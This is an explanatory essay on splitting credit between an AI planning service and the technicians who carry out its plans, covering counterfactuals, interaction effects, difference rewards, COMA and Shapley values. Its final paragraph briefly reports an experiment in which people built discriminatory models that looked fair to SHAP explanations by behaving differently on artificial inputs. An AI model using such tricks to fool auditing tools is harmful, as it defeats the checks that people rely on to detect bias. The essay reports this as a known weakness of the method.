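# Splitting credit between an AI planner and the people who carry out its plans

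## The problem of splitting credit between a planner and an executor

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each contributor added to a joint result. Economists face it when they estimate a team member's worth to a firm, and computer scientists when they train several programs on one shared score. A newer form arises when an AI system writes a plan and a person carries it out.

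Suppose a packaging machine stops, and a planning service that runs on a language model reads the fault codes and tells a technician to replace a sensor, tighten a belt and restart the machine. The technician does the work and switches the machine on, and it either runs or doesn't. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) describes growing interest in using language models for technical support, and warns that they can give convincing but incorrect answers, which in repair work may lead to unsafe actions.

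The service is the *planner*, which writes the plan or advice and does not act on the world itself. The technician is the *executor*, who carries out the plan and may change or reject it. The single result that comes back is a *joint outcome*, which the planner, the executor and chance produce together.

Whether a repair succeeds or fails, it is hard to tell from the outcome alone how much the planner and the executor each contributed. A machine may be running because the plan was good and the technician carried it out competently, because an experienced technician quietly corrected a bad plan, or because a loose connector slipped back into place when someone opened the panel.

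Credit is hard to split partly because executors often *override* the planner, meaning they decide to depart from its plan or advice. In *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024), customer-support workers who saw AI suggestions for what to type to a customer adopted 38% of them on average. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) works through a hospital example in which an AI system proposes treatment C for a patient with sepsis, a clinician accepts or overrides the proposal, and the patient does badly. Even if an analyst could establish that the patient would have done better had the AI proposed treatment E, this would not show that E is the better treatment, because the proposal might have improved the outcome by prompting the clinician to do something else.

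### Who needs the split

Developers who train a planner on outcomes need to split credit between planner and executor, because the planner learns from results that depend on both. David Silver and Richard Sutton's essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) proposes that AI assistants learn from signals such as whether a user found a cake tasty or how tired the user felt after exercise. But if the cook forgot the baking powder, a good recipe gets a low score. Over thousands of cakes, the effect of forgetful cooks may cancel out if they are equally common for every recipe, but it won't if careful cooks pick the ambitious recipes.

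This problem is well known in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn together by trial and error. The programs all share one reward, as Amato (2026) explains in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that a shared reward makes training simple but gives the same score to the program that corrected an answer and the program that spoiled it.

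A plant manager choosing between two planning services would use the split differently, to find out which service will leave more machines running in this plant, with these technicians. If the day shift tried one service and the night shift the other, any difference in results could come from the services or from the shifts.

Other people have to decide how much to pay or blame the executor. An employer may offer a bonus per successful repair, and after an accident someone will ask whether the technician should have known better than to follow the plan. The plan may even be criminal. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) asked participants to judge a case in which an AI instructs a person to make money by hacking bank accounts and the person does it. Unlike the manager, people who assign blame usually care about one event.

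### One outcome per case

The natural way to find out what the plan contributed would be to look at a *counterfactual*: what would have happened had one thing, such as the plan, been different. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the standard account of why nobody can look. Write $Y_{AI}(u)$ for the outcome of repair job $u$ under the AI plan, and $Y_{std}(u)$ for the outcome of the same job under the standard plan. The effect of the AI plan on that job, relative to the standard one, is

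$$Y_{AI}(u) - Y_{std}(u).$$

A technician carries out only one plan on a given job, so we can't observe how the same job would have turned out under another plan. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

Some everyday cases seem to avoid this problem. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off, for example, appears to see both outcomes. Holland replies that this person assumes that the response doesn't depend on when the trial happens ("temporal stability") and that the first trial doesn't affect the second ("causal transience"). Both assumptions are often reasonable for physical devices.

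Software can come close to meeting them, since an engineer can restore a saved state and run the program again. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization* uses this ability to remove one program from a team while keeping the others fixed. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) gives a more detailed procedure, which replays a recorded run but replaces chosen actions with those of a default program. The algorithm reuses the recorded events until the replay diverges from the recording. It then draws new actions from the original program and new consequences from the simulated environment.

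Even so, one re-run proves little. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) applied three repair methods to 536 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Methods that had the agents reflect on or critique their work showed no consistent advantage over starting the task again, and the repairs came mainly from random variation between runs. If an engineer swaps the plan and a single re-run succeeds, the success may therefore be due to chance. A better test is to run each plan many times and compare the success rates, which is tedious but possible.

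A person can't be made to forget a plan and try the task again without it. A workshop could break the machine again in exactly the same way, but the technician would still remember the first repair. The customer-support study provides some direct evidence of this, because the AI system sometimes crashed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that during these outages, workers who had been using the system still finished chats roughly 15% to 25% faster than they had before they first used it. This gain was small in outages one month after adoption and larger after three months. It appeared among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who often ignored them. Outages were rare, the estimates are noisy, and the chats during outages may have been of a different kind. Still, the pattern looks like learning. If so, an employer who switches the AI off for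 comparison won't see how the same workers would have performed if they had never used it.

People also react to the test itself. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, paid software developers $50 an hour to work on their own open-source projects and randomly allowed or disallowed AI on each task (METR, 2026). Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR's raw estimates were that AI cut task time by 18% for developers returning from an earlier study and by 4% for new recruits, but both uncertainty ranges included zero. METR considered these estimates unreliable and probably too low, since the missing tasks were likely the ones where AI would have helped most.

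### Average credit and single-case credit

*Average credit* is a party's contribution over many cases. *Single-case credit* is its contribution to one particular outcome. An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that a firm knows, from a very large number of comparable repairs, how often the machine runs afterwards:

| | Typical technician | This technician | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
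| Standard plan | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 |
| AI plan | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |

The standard plan and the typical technician are *defaults*, which stand in for a party in the comparison. The zeros are there because a plan repairs nothing if nobody carries it out.

Holland's "statistical solution" to the missing outcome is to estimate an average effect instead of the effect on a single job. This means assigning the AI plan to some jobs at random and the standard plan to the others, then subtracting the standard plan's success rate from the AI plan's. In this example, the AI plan raises the typical technician's success rate from 0.50 to 0.60. That may be all a manager needs to know to choose a planner, just as Holland's state education director wants the best reading program for every first grader in the state. But Holland warns that when effects vary widely from one unit to the next, the average "may be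 irrelevant" to the particular unit someone cares about.

A randomized trial can't show exactly how many of the AI plan's successes would have failed under the standard plan. Of 100 jobs with typical technicians, the AI plan would fix 60 and the standard plan would fix 50. The 60 may include all of the 50, in which case the AI plan fixes 10 machines that the standard plan wouldn't and fails on none that the standard plan would fix. Or only 10 jobs may succeed under both plans, in which case the AI plan fixes 50 machines that the standard plan wouldn't and fails on 40 that it would. The average effect is 0.10 in both cases, and a randomized trial of any size would find the same success rates. So when a machine runs after an AI plan, the probability that it would have failed under the standard plan could be anywhere from 10 in 60 (17%) to 50 in 60 (83%).

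A quantity like that 17%-to-83% probability is *non-identifiable*. As Triantafyllou and colleagues define the term, this means that two causal models can share the same diagram of what influences what, and match on everything observable, yet give different values for the quantity. An analyst who wants a single number needs an extra assumption, for instance that the AI plan never spoils a job the standard plan would have fixed. That assumption selects the first story and gives 17%. Triantafyllou and colleagues rely on an assumption of this kind, which they call noise monotonicity. A trial could refute the repair version of the assumption by finding a class of machines on which the standard plan does better, but it could not confirm it.

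### The part that belongs to the pair

This technician's column raises a difficulty that would remain even if every missing outcome were visible. Going from the standard plan to the AI plan, with a typical technician, adds 0.10. Going from a typical technician to this one, with the standard plan, adds 0.05. If the two gains simply added up, the AI plan and this technician would together succeed at a rate of 0.65. They succeed at 0.80. The difference is the *interaction*, the part of the outcome that appears only when a particular planner and executor are combined:

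$$0.80 - 0.60 - 0.55 + 0.50 = 0.15$$

This technician may understand why the AI plan puts the steps in an unusual order, while others get confused and improvise. The formula can't determine whether the plan or the technician deserves credit for that, because it treats the two alike. Exchanging their roles swaps 0.60 and 0.55 but leaves the result unchanged. Data from more repairs would make the estimate of 0.15 more precise, but wouldn't determine how much of it to credit to either party.

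The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued this point about attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974). If two men lay bricks, he wrote, counting each man's bricks is a fair measure of his work. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks is absurd. When causes interact, Lewontin held, dividing an individual event between them is "conceptually impossible". Holland's complaint is milder, because he thinks the plan has a definite effect on a given job, though nobody can observe it, whereas Lewontin denies that there is any definite share.

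Economists have made a similar distinction. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that finding out what each member adds to a team's output may cost so much that firms pay for effort instead. A reply, *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams*, distinguishes that practical difficulty from the "fundamental impossibility" of isolating each member's contribution when team members have a synergy.

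Lewontin's argument rules out reading the whole result as a sum of natural shares, one per party. We can still ask how often this technician would succeed with a different plan, and that question has an answer whether or not the parties interact. Lewontin also showed that such analyses are local, meaning that a gene can seem to matter a lot or hardly at all depending on which environments are common. The 0.15 interaction is local in the same way, because a firm with a better standard plan or more skilled typical technicians would start from different defaults and might compute a smaller interaction for the same AI plan and technician.

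The usual methods split credit by a rule. A *difference reward* is the joint outcome minus the outcome had one party been absent or replaced by a default. A *counterfactual baseline* is the expected outcome averaged over the other actions a party might have taken, and the method subtracts it from the value of the action the party took. The *Shapley value* is a party's added value averaged over all orders in which the parties could join. It requires a *coalition value* for each subset of the parties, which is the outcome that subset would achieve without the rest. All of these methods require outcomes that did not happen. When the executor is a person, researchers often compute those outcomes with a *human model*, a program that stands in for the person. The resulting credit depends on how closely the program behaves like the person.

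## Difference rewards and counterfactual baselines

The difference reward, the simplest of these rules, came from NASA research in the 1990s on systems of many learning programs, such as the routers in a computer network. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, call the whole system's score the *world utility*, $G$. Each program, or *agent*, learns by trying to raise its own score. The designer has to define the agents' scores so that pursuing them also produces a high $G$.

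Giving every agent $G$ itself as its score works badly in a large system, because so many other agents affect $G$ that no agent can tell how its own actions changed $G$.

### What makes a good score

Wolpert and Tumer look for two properties. A score is *factored* if any change in the agent's action that raises the score also raises $G$, everything else being equal. It is *learnable* if it depends strongly on what the agent does and weakly on everything else. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, define learnability as a signal-to-noise ratio. For two possible moves $a$ and $b$, it is roughly

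$$\text{learnability} = \frac{|\text{average score after } a - \text{average score after } b|}{\text{spread of the score due to everything else}}.$$

Suppose a firm pays each of its forty technicians a bonus based on the total number of machines running. That bonus is factored, since every good repair raises the total, but a technician would struggle to learn anything from it. A bonus for each bolt tightened would be easy to learn from, but it would also reward tightening bolts that should be left alone, so it isn't factored.

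Scores of the form $G$ minus something are always factored, provided that the "something" doesn't depend on the agent's own move. Write $z_i$ for the move of agent $i$ and $z_{-i}$ for everyone else's moves. A *difference utility* is

$$U_i(z) = G(z_i, z_{-i}) - D(z_{-i}),$$

where $D$ can be any function of the other agents' moves. Now let agent $i$ switch from move $a$ to move $b$ while the others keep theirs. $D$ is the same before and after, so it cancels:

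$$U_i(b, z_{-i}) - U_i(a, z_{-i}) = G(b, z_{-i}) - G(a, z_{-i}).$$

The agent's score therefore rises exactly when $G$ rises, and by the same amount, so the designer can choose $D$ to remove as much noise as possible.

Wolpert and Tumer propose two versions. The *wonderful life utility* subtracts what $G$ would have been with the agent's move "clamped" to a fixed value, such as doing nothing. It is named after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees his town as it would be if he had never lived. The *aristocrat utility* subtracts the average of $G$ over all the agent's possible moves. Under fairly mild approximations, it is the most learnable difference utility, but the average can be hard to compute.

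Neither version is meant to divide $G$ into shares, and one of Wolpert and Tumer's test problems illustrates why a designer might not want to. In it, 168 agents each pick one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with $x$ guests is worth $x e^{-x/6}$, which peaks at six guests, and $G$ is the total for the week. If the guests split each night's value equally, their shares add up to $G$, and each guest gets $e^{-x/6}$. That share is higher on emptier nights, so self-interested agents spread out until every night has 24 guests, which makes $G$ about 3.1. $G$ would be about 13.2 if six nights had six guests each and the other 132 agents all went on the seventh. With wonderful life scores, no agent in that better arrangement gains by moving, even though the scores add up to only about 1.2.

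In software tests, these scores did much better than a shared reward. Tumer and Wolpert had 100 agents choose which of 100 faulty measuring devices to combine so that their errors cancelled out. Agents that shared one reward struggled to learn, while agents with the aristocrat utility did best. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari had agents pack 20 items into as few bins as possible. With the wonderful life utility, 72% of runs came within one bin of the best result, compared with none with a shared reward. Both problems have an exact formula for $G$, though, so working out the outcome that didn't happen takes almost no computation.

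### COMA: a learned critic in place of re-runs

Most tasks have no such formula. Re-running them in a simulator takes an extra simulation for every agent, and some systems can't return to an earlier state at all. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) studies one such system, the strategy video game StarCraft. Its method, COMA, trains a neural network to predict the missing outcomes.

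In COMA, each unit in a battle has its own *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action based on what that unit has seen. All units receive the same reward, which depends mainly on the damage they do and take. A second network, the *critic*, is used only during training. It takes as input the state of the whole battlefield, $s$, and the actions of all the units, $\mathbf{u}$, and learns to predict the total future reward, $Q(s,\mathbf{u})$.

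To score unit $a$, the algorithm gives the critic the actions that the other units actually took, $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$, and reads off a prediction for every action $u'$ that unit $a$ could have taken. It averages these predictions, weighting each one by the probability that unit $a$ would have chosen that action given its history $\tau^a$. This average is the counterfactual baseline. The unit's *advantage* is the prediction for what actually happened minus the baseline:

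$$A^a(s,\mathbf{u}) = Q(s,\mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi^a(u' \mid \tau^a)\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, u')\big).$$

Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 10 if a unit attacks, 6 if it retreats and 4 if it waits, and the unit's policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The baseline is 7.5, so attacking has an advantage of 2.5 and waiting has an advantage of −3.5. Training makes attacking more likely and waiting less likely.

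This is the aristocrat utility, with the critic supplying the values. Earlier researchers had mostly avoided that utility because the score depends on the policy and the policy depends on the score. COMA escapes the problem because it adjusts the policy directly, in proportion to the advantage times the gradient of the log probability of the chosen action. The baseline $b$ doesn't depend on which action the unit took, so on average it contributes nothing to the adjustment:

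$$\sum_{u} \pi(u)\, \nabla \log \pi(u)\, b = b\, \nabla \sum_{u} \pi(u) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The baseline makes learning less noisy without changing its average direction. COMA also needs no hand-picked default action, because it uses each unit's own mix of actions instead.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA's unit-specific baseline by replacing it with one shared by all units and keeping the rest of the method. COMA won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of battles in four scenarios, against 83%, 71%, 76% and 39% with the shared baseline. The unit-specific baseline therefore added 4 to 10 percentage points. In the last scenario, a simple hand-written rule won 63% of the time, well above COMA's average. Amato's *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes COMA as very influential but no longer widely used, because newer methods tend to beat it.

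The critic's outputs are also only predictions. Its training data never includes the same battle replayed with one action changed, so it has to generalize from other battles in which units did something similar. For actions that units have rarely tried, it has little data to generalize from.

### Choosing the default

Methods that clamp an agent's action to a fixed default need a good default. Any default gives a factored score, but some leave much more noise than others. Wolpert and colleagues simulated 100 people who each chose three of four music formats and were happier when their friends chose the same ones. Clamping a person's choice to "no formats" measures what that person adds by being there, which is how an economist might measure it. Clamping it to "all four formats", which nobody could choose, worked better by more than two orders of magnitude.

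*Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control* (Huang, 2027) takes the default action from experience. The task is to steer several simulated cars that start close together past oncoming vehicles. A steering angle can take any value in a range, so COMA's sum over possible actions no longer works. Averaging over randomly chosen angles doesn't solve this, because the critic's predictions may be unreliable for angles the cars have hardly ever used. Huang's method, SAFE, instead draws one of the agent's own past actions and uses the critic's prediction for that action as the baseline.

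The default therefore changes as the agent learns. Early in training, the default for two of the cars was most often close to "straight ahead". After 100,000 rounds it was mostly a gentle left turn, because the cars had learned to steer left around obstacles.

With three cars and two obstacles, SAFE crashed in 6.7% of runs and COMA in 99.3%. That comparison is unfair to COMA, which could use only five coarse maneuvers, such as "left lane" and "faster". In a fairer test, where every method could steer freely, SAFE still beat a fixed default of steering straight ahead, a default equal to the mean of 32 past actions, and a version of COMA with sampled angles. Puzzlingly, averaging the critic's predictions over many past actions worked worse than using the prediction for a single one. Huang blames added bias, but averaging more draws from the same pool leaves the expected baseline unchanged.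 Each experiment had only three runs, so some of these differences may be luck.

If a firm used a default like this for technicians, it would compare each one with their own usual practice. Technicians would earn credit for improving, and a consistently excellent one would earn about zero. That may suit training, but it would be a strange way to set bonuses.

### Credit in the repair example

The firm in the invented repair example already knows its success rates, so it can compute difference rewards without a critic. With this technician, the AI plan's success rate is 0.80 and the standard plan's is 0.55, so the planner's difference reward against the standard plan is $0.80 - 0.55 = 0.25$.

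The technician's difference reward is $0.80 - 0.60 = 0.20$ if the default is a typical technician with the same plan, and $0.80 - 0 = 0.80$ if the default is no technician. So the firm can quadruple the technician's credit for the same repair by switching from the first default to the second.

With the standard plan and the typical technician as defaults, the two rewards sum to 0.45, which is less than the success rate of 0.80 but more than the 0.30 that the pair gains over both defaults together ($0.80 - 0.50$). The extra 0.15 over that gain is the interaction between plan and technician, which is included in full in both rewards. If the technician's default is instead no technician at all, the rewards sum to 1.05, which is more than the success rate itself.

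Whether we subtract 0.60 or 0 from the technician's score doesn't matter for training, because it changes the size of the score but not which actions raise it. The size matters a great deal to an employer paying out a fixed bonus pool, since difference rewards can add up to more money than the pool contains.

The aristocrat utility gives different numbers again. Suppose the planner sends this technician the AI plan 60% of the time and the standard plan 40% of the time. Its average success rate is $0.6 \times 0.80 + 0.4 \times 0.55 = 0.70$, so the AI plan earns 0.10 and the standard plan earns −0.15. This can help a planner learn which of its plans are better. But a planner that always sent the AI plan would earn $0.80 - 0.80 = 0$, so a manager can't use the aristocrat utility to decide whether the planner is worth buying.

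### Why the planner can score zero

In all of these calculations, 0.55 is the success rate when this technician receives the standard plan and responds to it. The comparison keeps the technician the same but lets their actions change with the plan. COMA's baseline instead holds the other party's *actions* fixed, which is a serious problem for a planner.

Let $s$ be the state of the broken machine, $p$ the plan and $e$ everything the technician does to the machine. Suppose the plan affects the result only through the technician's actions. Once we know that the technician replaced the sensor, tightened the belt and pressed the switch, it makes no difference what the plan said. In symbols,

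$$Q(s, p, e) = Q(s, e).$$

Putting this into COMA's formula gives the planner an advantage of

$$A_P = Q(s,p,e) - \sum_{p'} \pi_P(p' \mid s)\, Q(s,p',e) = Q(s,e) - Q(s,e)\sum_{p'} \pi_P(p' \mid s) = 0,$$

because the probabilities of the possible plans add up to one. The planner gets zero for a brilliant plan and zero for a dangerous one, and learns nothing from either. A difference reward that swaps the plan but freezes the technician's actions is zero for the same reason, and a planner has indeed scored zero in a gridworld experiment with a simulated human.

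The technician may not get the credit either. COMA compares the technician's actions with what this technician would usually do given the same plan. If the technician always follows plans exactly, there is no difference, so the technician's advantage is also zero and neither party gets any credit, even though the machine runs.

This problem doesn't arise in the same way in StarCraft, where Foerster and colleagues assume that all units choose their actions simultaneously. No unit responds to another's action in the same step, whereas a technician reads the plan before acting.

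Wolpert and Tumer's 1999 proof that difference utilities are factored assumes that the other agents keep their moves when one agent changes its own, but a plan is meant to change what somebody else does. For systems that unfold over time, they guarantee that the wonderful life utility is factored if the clamp covers the agent's whole *effect set*, meaning everything that a change in its action would alter. A planner's effect set includes the technician's actions, so clamping the plan alone doesn't meet that condition.

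Clamping the plan and the technician's actions together does give the planner a factored score. But if the clamp means that nobody touches the machine, that score is the entire outcome, including all the noise from the technician's good and bad days. The table compares this choice with the other two.

| What the comparison changes | Success rate in the comparison | Planner's credit |
|---|---|---|
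| Standard plan, same actions by the technician | 0.80 | 0 |
| Standard plan, and the technician responds to it | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| No plan and no actions | 0 | 0.80 |

Amato describes a similar failure in a standard test problem, in which agents face two doors with a tiger behind one of them. They can listen for faint clues before opening a door. A critic that is given the tiger's position, as COMA's critic would be, assigns no value to listening, because listening doesn't move the tiger. But the agents can't see the tiger, so without listening they can only guess. As in the technician example, where the critic has the technician's finished work, the critic's extra information makes a useful step look redundant.

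The planner's score is exactly zero only if $e$ records everything relevant about the work. A maintenance log might contain only "sensor replaced". If one plan leads technicians to seat the sensor properly and another doesn't, knowing the plan still helps the critic predict success, even with the log as input. The planner then gets some credit, but the amount depends on how much the log leaves out.

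### Letting the executor respond

The repair is to treat the executor as part of the world that the planner acts on. A plan's value is then the average result over everything the technician might do after reading it:

$$V(s,p) = \sum_{e} \pi_E(e \mid s,p)\, Q(s,e).$$

Here $\pi_E(e \mid s,p)$ is the probability that the technician does $e$ on receiving plan $p$. The planner's advantage compares this value with the average over the plans it might have sent:

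$$A_P(s,p) = V(s,p) - \sum_{p'} \pi_P(p' \mid s)\, V(s,p').$$

*Learning to Communicate Using Counterfactual Reasoning* (Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to software agents that send each other messages. To value a message, the algorithm calculates how likely each receiver is to take each action after reading it, then averages the critic's predictions over those actions, weighted by their likelihood. The paper contrasts this with an earlier method that rewards a message for changing what the receiver does, whether or not the change is an improvement. The new method beat COMA and another established method in four simulated tasks.

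The calculation requires the receivers' policies. These are easy to get when the receivers are programs in the same training run, but nobody has the technician's policy written down. Vanneste and colleagues also train the receivers to pay attention to messages, which a developer can't do with a firm's staff.

The planner's credit requires only $V(s,p)$, the average outcome when people receive plan $p$ for a fault of type $s$, and not $\pi_E$ or $Q(s,e)$ separately. If the planner chooses at random among several plans for the same kind of fault, the jobs under each plan will be alike on average, in both the machines' condition and the technicians' skill. The average outcome under each plan then estimates $V(s,p)$. This average already reflects what the technicians did with the plan, so we don't need a simulator or a model of a person to compute the sum over $e$.

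This shortcut fails unless the planner chooses plans at random. If it saves its most ambitious plans for the worst faults, those plans will look worse than they are. If it always sends the same plan for a given fault, nobody finds out how people would respond to a different one. The plans needn't be equally likely, as long as each plan in the comparison has some chance of being chosen and the firm records that chance. The analysis can then give more weight to jobs whose plans were unlikely to be chosen.

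With the 60/40 mix above, the planner's score on one job is $1 - 0.70 = 0.30$ if the machine runs and $0 - 0.70 = -0.70$ if it doesn't. On any one job, this score may reflect luck or a careless technician. Over many jobs, it averages 0.10 for the AI plan and −0.15 for the standard plan, the same values as before. With 100 jobs under each plan, the standard error of the gap between the two success rates is about 0.06, so a true gap of 0.25 would be easy to detect. For typical technicians, the gap is only 0.10 and the standard error is about 0.07, so the firm would need several hundred jobs under each plan to be reasonably sure of the gap.

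The resulting credit applies to the planner only when it works with these people, as they respond now. Vanneste and colleagues note that a message changes in value as its receivers learn. Human receivers learn too, as the customer-support workers apparently did from their AI suggestions. A firm that keeps using a planner would therefore have to continue varying the plans so that the baseline stays up to date.

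Agogino and Tumer (2009), in *Learning Indirect Actions in Complex Domains*, made an early attempt to train advisers of people this way. They designed rewards for software agents that make suggestions to human air traffic controllers, some of whom won't follow them. The agents improved performance by up to 20% over human controllers alone, and the gain shrank gradually as fewer controllers followed the suggestions. The experiments combined historical data with simulated traffic, so they could show what happens if a given number of controllers ignore the advice, but not how many real controllers would ignore it.

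### The executor's own credit

The same method works less well for the technician. The firm could assign jobs to technicians at random, give each of them the AI plan, and compare this technician's success rate with the typical rate. That would yield the average credit of 0.20, but it wouldn't show whether the technician was right to skip step four of the plan on Tuesday.

To credit a decision like that, the firm needs to know what would have happened if the technician had done something else with the same plan and the same machine. COMA's baseline requires this for every action the technician might have taken, and each action's probability. A developer controls the planner and can randomize its plans, but nobody has that control over the technician's choices. The firm could randomly tell technicians to follow or skip step four, but that instruction would be a new plan, which they could also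 override. The experiment would measure the effect of the instruction, not the quality of the technician's own judgment.

Records of past overrides can mislead badly because a technician's reason for overriding the plan may also affect whether the repair succeeds. Suppose that this technician smells burnt insulation on 20 of every 100 jobs and departs from the AI plan on exactly those jobs. Ten of the 20 machines then run, whereas only four would have run under the original plan, so overriding raises the success rate on those machines by 30 percentage points. On the other 80 jobs, the technician follows the plan and 70 machines run. The firm's records therefore show a success rate of 50% for overrides and 87.5% for following the plan, which makes overriding appear to lower the success rate by 37.5 points. An analyst could correct the comparison if the records mentioned the smell, but a planning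 service that reads only fault codes would have no record of it.

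## Shapley values and what it means to remove a partner

The Shapley value, unlike the difference reward, always gives the parties shares that add up to the amount being divided. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 in *A value for n-person games* to work out what taking part in a game is worth to each player.

### The formula and its axioms

The formula averages what a party adds over all the orders in which the parties could join. Write $n$ for the number of parties and $v(S)$ for the coalition value of a group $S$. For each order $r$, let $B_r$ be the group that joins before party $i$. Party $i$ then gets

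$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{r} \Big( v(B_r \cup \{i\}) - v(B_r) \Big).$$

The sum runs over all $n!$ possible orders, so dividing by $n!$ gives the average. Two parties can join in only two orders, so each gets the average of what it adds when it joins first and when it joins second.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies a short list of conditions, or axioms. The usual modern list has four:

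- Efficiency: the credits add up to the outcome with everyone minus the outcome with no one.
- Symmetry: two parties that add the same amount to every group get the same credit.
- Null player: a party that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if an outcome is the sum of two others, such as weekday repairs and weekend repairs, each party's credit is the sum of its credits for the two.

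Shapley himself used three, because his version of efficiency also covers null players, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* shows.

### Absence and replacement

The axioms apply only once somebody has supplied the coalition values. Shapley took these as given and explicitly assumed that they represent the game adequately. In the repair example, we have to choose between at least two sensible meanings of "without the technician".

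| Who takes part | Success rate if removal means absence | Success rate if removal means replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 |
| Planner only | 0 | 0.60 |
| Technician only | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the absence version, nobody touches the machine when the technician is missing. When the planner is missing, the technician works from the standard plan, as in a firm that never bought the AI service. The planner adds nothing if it joins first and $0.80 - 0.55 = 0.25$ if it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.125. The technician adds 0.55 if they join first and 0.80 if they join second, for an average of 0.675, and the two shares add up to 0.80, the success rate when both work together.

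In the replacement version, a typical technician replaces this one and the standard plan replaces the AI plan. The planner adds 0.10 or 0.25, depending on which partner joins first, so it gets the average, 0.175. The technician adds 0.05 or 0.20 and gets 0.125. Their shares sum to 0.30, the pair's gain over a typical technician following the standard plan.

The technician gets more than five times as much credit as the planner in the first version, but less than the planner in the second. Both versions are correct. The first might suit two business partners splitting their revenue, while the second might suit a firm that could quickly hire another technician.

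The absence version treats the two partners unequally, because it replaces a missing planner with a standard plan but doesn't replace a missing technician. The technician therefore gets credit for all the machines they would have fixed using the standard plan, and whoever wrote that plan gets none. If, without the AI service, the technician had no instructions and fixed only 30% of machines, the planner's credit would double to 0.25.

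In the absence version, a planner that can do nothing alone receives credit for at most half of what it adds, because it adds zero whenever it joins first. Suppose a better plan got every machine running with this technician. It would add 0.45 over the standard plan, and the planner and technician would each receive half of that gain, or 0.225.

The planner can also lose credit when people learn from its plans. In the customer-support study, workers seemed to keep some of what they had learned from the AI when it was down. If months of AI plans raised this technician's success rate with the standard plan from 0.55 to 0.65, while the rate with the AI plan stayed at 0.80, the planner's credit would fall from 0.125 to 0.075. The credit would fall because "without the planner" here means switching it off today, after the technician has already learned from it. To credit the planner for that learning,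 a firm would have to compare this technician with similar ones who had never used the AI service.

### Who gets the interaction

The replacement version also shows why the axioms leave room for only one answer. The gain of 0.30 has three pieces: 0.10 that appears whenever the planner takes part, 0.05 that appears whenever the technician does, and the interaction of 0.15, which appears only when both do. The technician is a null player in the first piece, so efficiency gives all of it to the planner. The technician gets all of the second piece for the same reason. In the third piece, each party adds nothing alone and 0.15 to the other, so symmetry gives them 0.075 each. Additivity then lets us add up the pieces:

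$$\phi_P = 0.10 + 0.075 = 0.175, \qquad \phi_T = 0.05 + 0.075 = 0.125.$$

With more parties the argument is the same, with one piece for every possible group.

The equal split of the interaction comes from the symmetry axiom, not from any data about repairs. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) show in *Asymmetric Shapley values* that without symmetry, any weighting of the possible orders satisfies the remaining axioms. The planner's credit could then be anything from 0.10 to 0.25.

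### The same dispute over missing inputs

Explainability researchers, who study why a machine-learning model made a particular prediction, have argued for years about what removal means. They treat the model's inputs as the players and its prediction as the joint outcome. A model that predicts income from age, education and marital status can't run with marital status left blank, so "removing" an input means filling it in somehow.

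SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a popular method of this kind. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out that one of its main algorithms, KernelSHAP, doesn't match SHAP's definition. The definition uses *conditional* values, which average the prediction over people who match the known inputs. KernelSHAP assumes that the inputs are independent, so in effect it computes *interventional* values, which fill in the missing inputs from the whole data set, whether or not they fit the known ones. The resulting combinations can be contradictory, as in Frye and colleagues' example of a person whose marital status is "never married" and whose household relationship is "husband".

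Dominik Janzing and colleagues defended the interventional version in 2020. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) summarizes their argument that, if the goal is to explain the algorithm, we can separate its inputs from the real-world quantities they stand for. An analyst can set the inputs at will, so it doesn't matter how the real quantities affect each other.

Kumar and colleagues describe the choice as a "catch-22". Conditional values can give credit to an input the model doesn't use at all, if it correlates with one the model does use. Some researchers welcome this because it can expose a stand-in for race or sex, while others find it paradoxical. Interventional values never credit an unused input, but they depend on how the model behaves on impossible cases, which it learned very little about in training. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment that exploited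 this weakness by building models that discriminated on realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates, so that the explanations made the models look fair.

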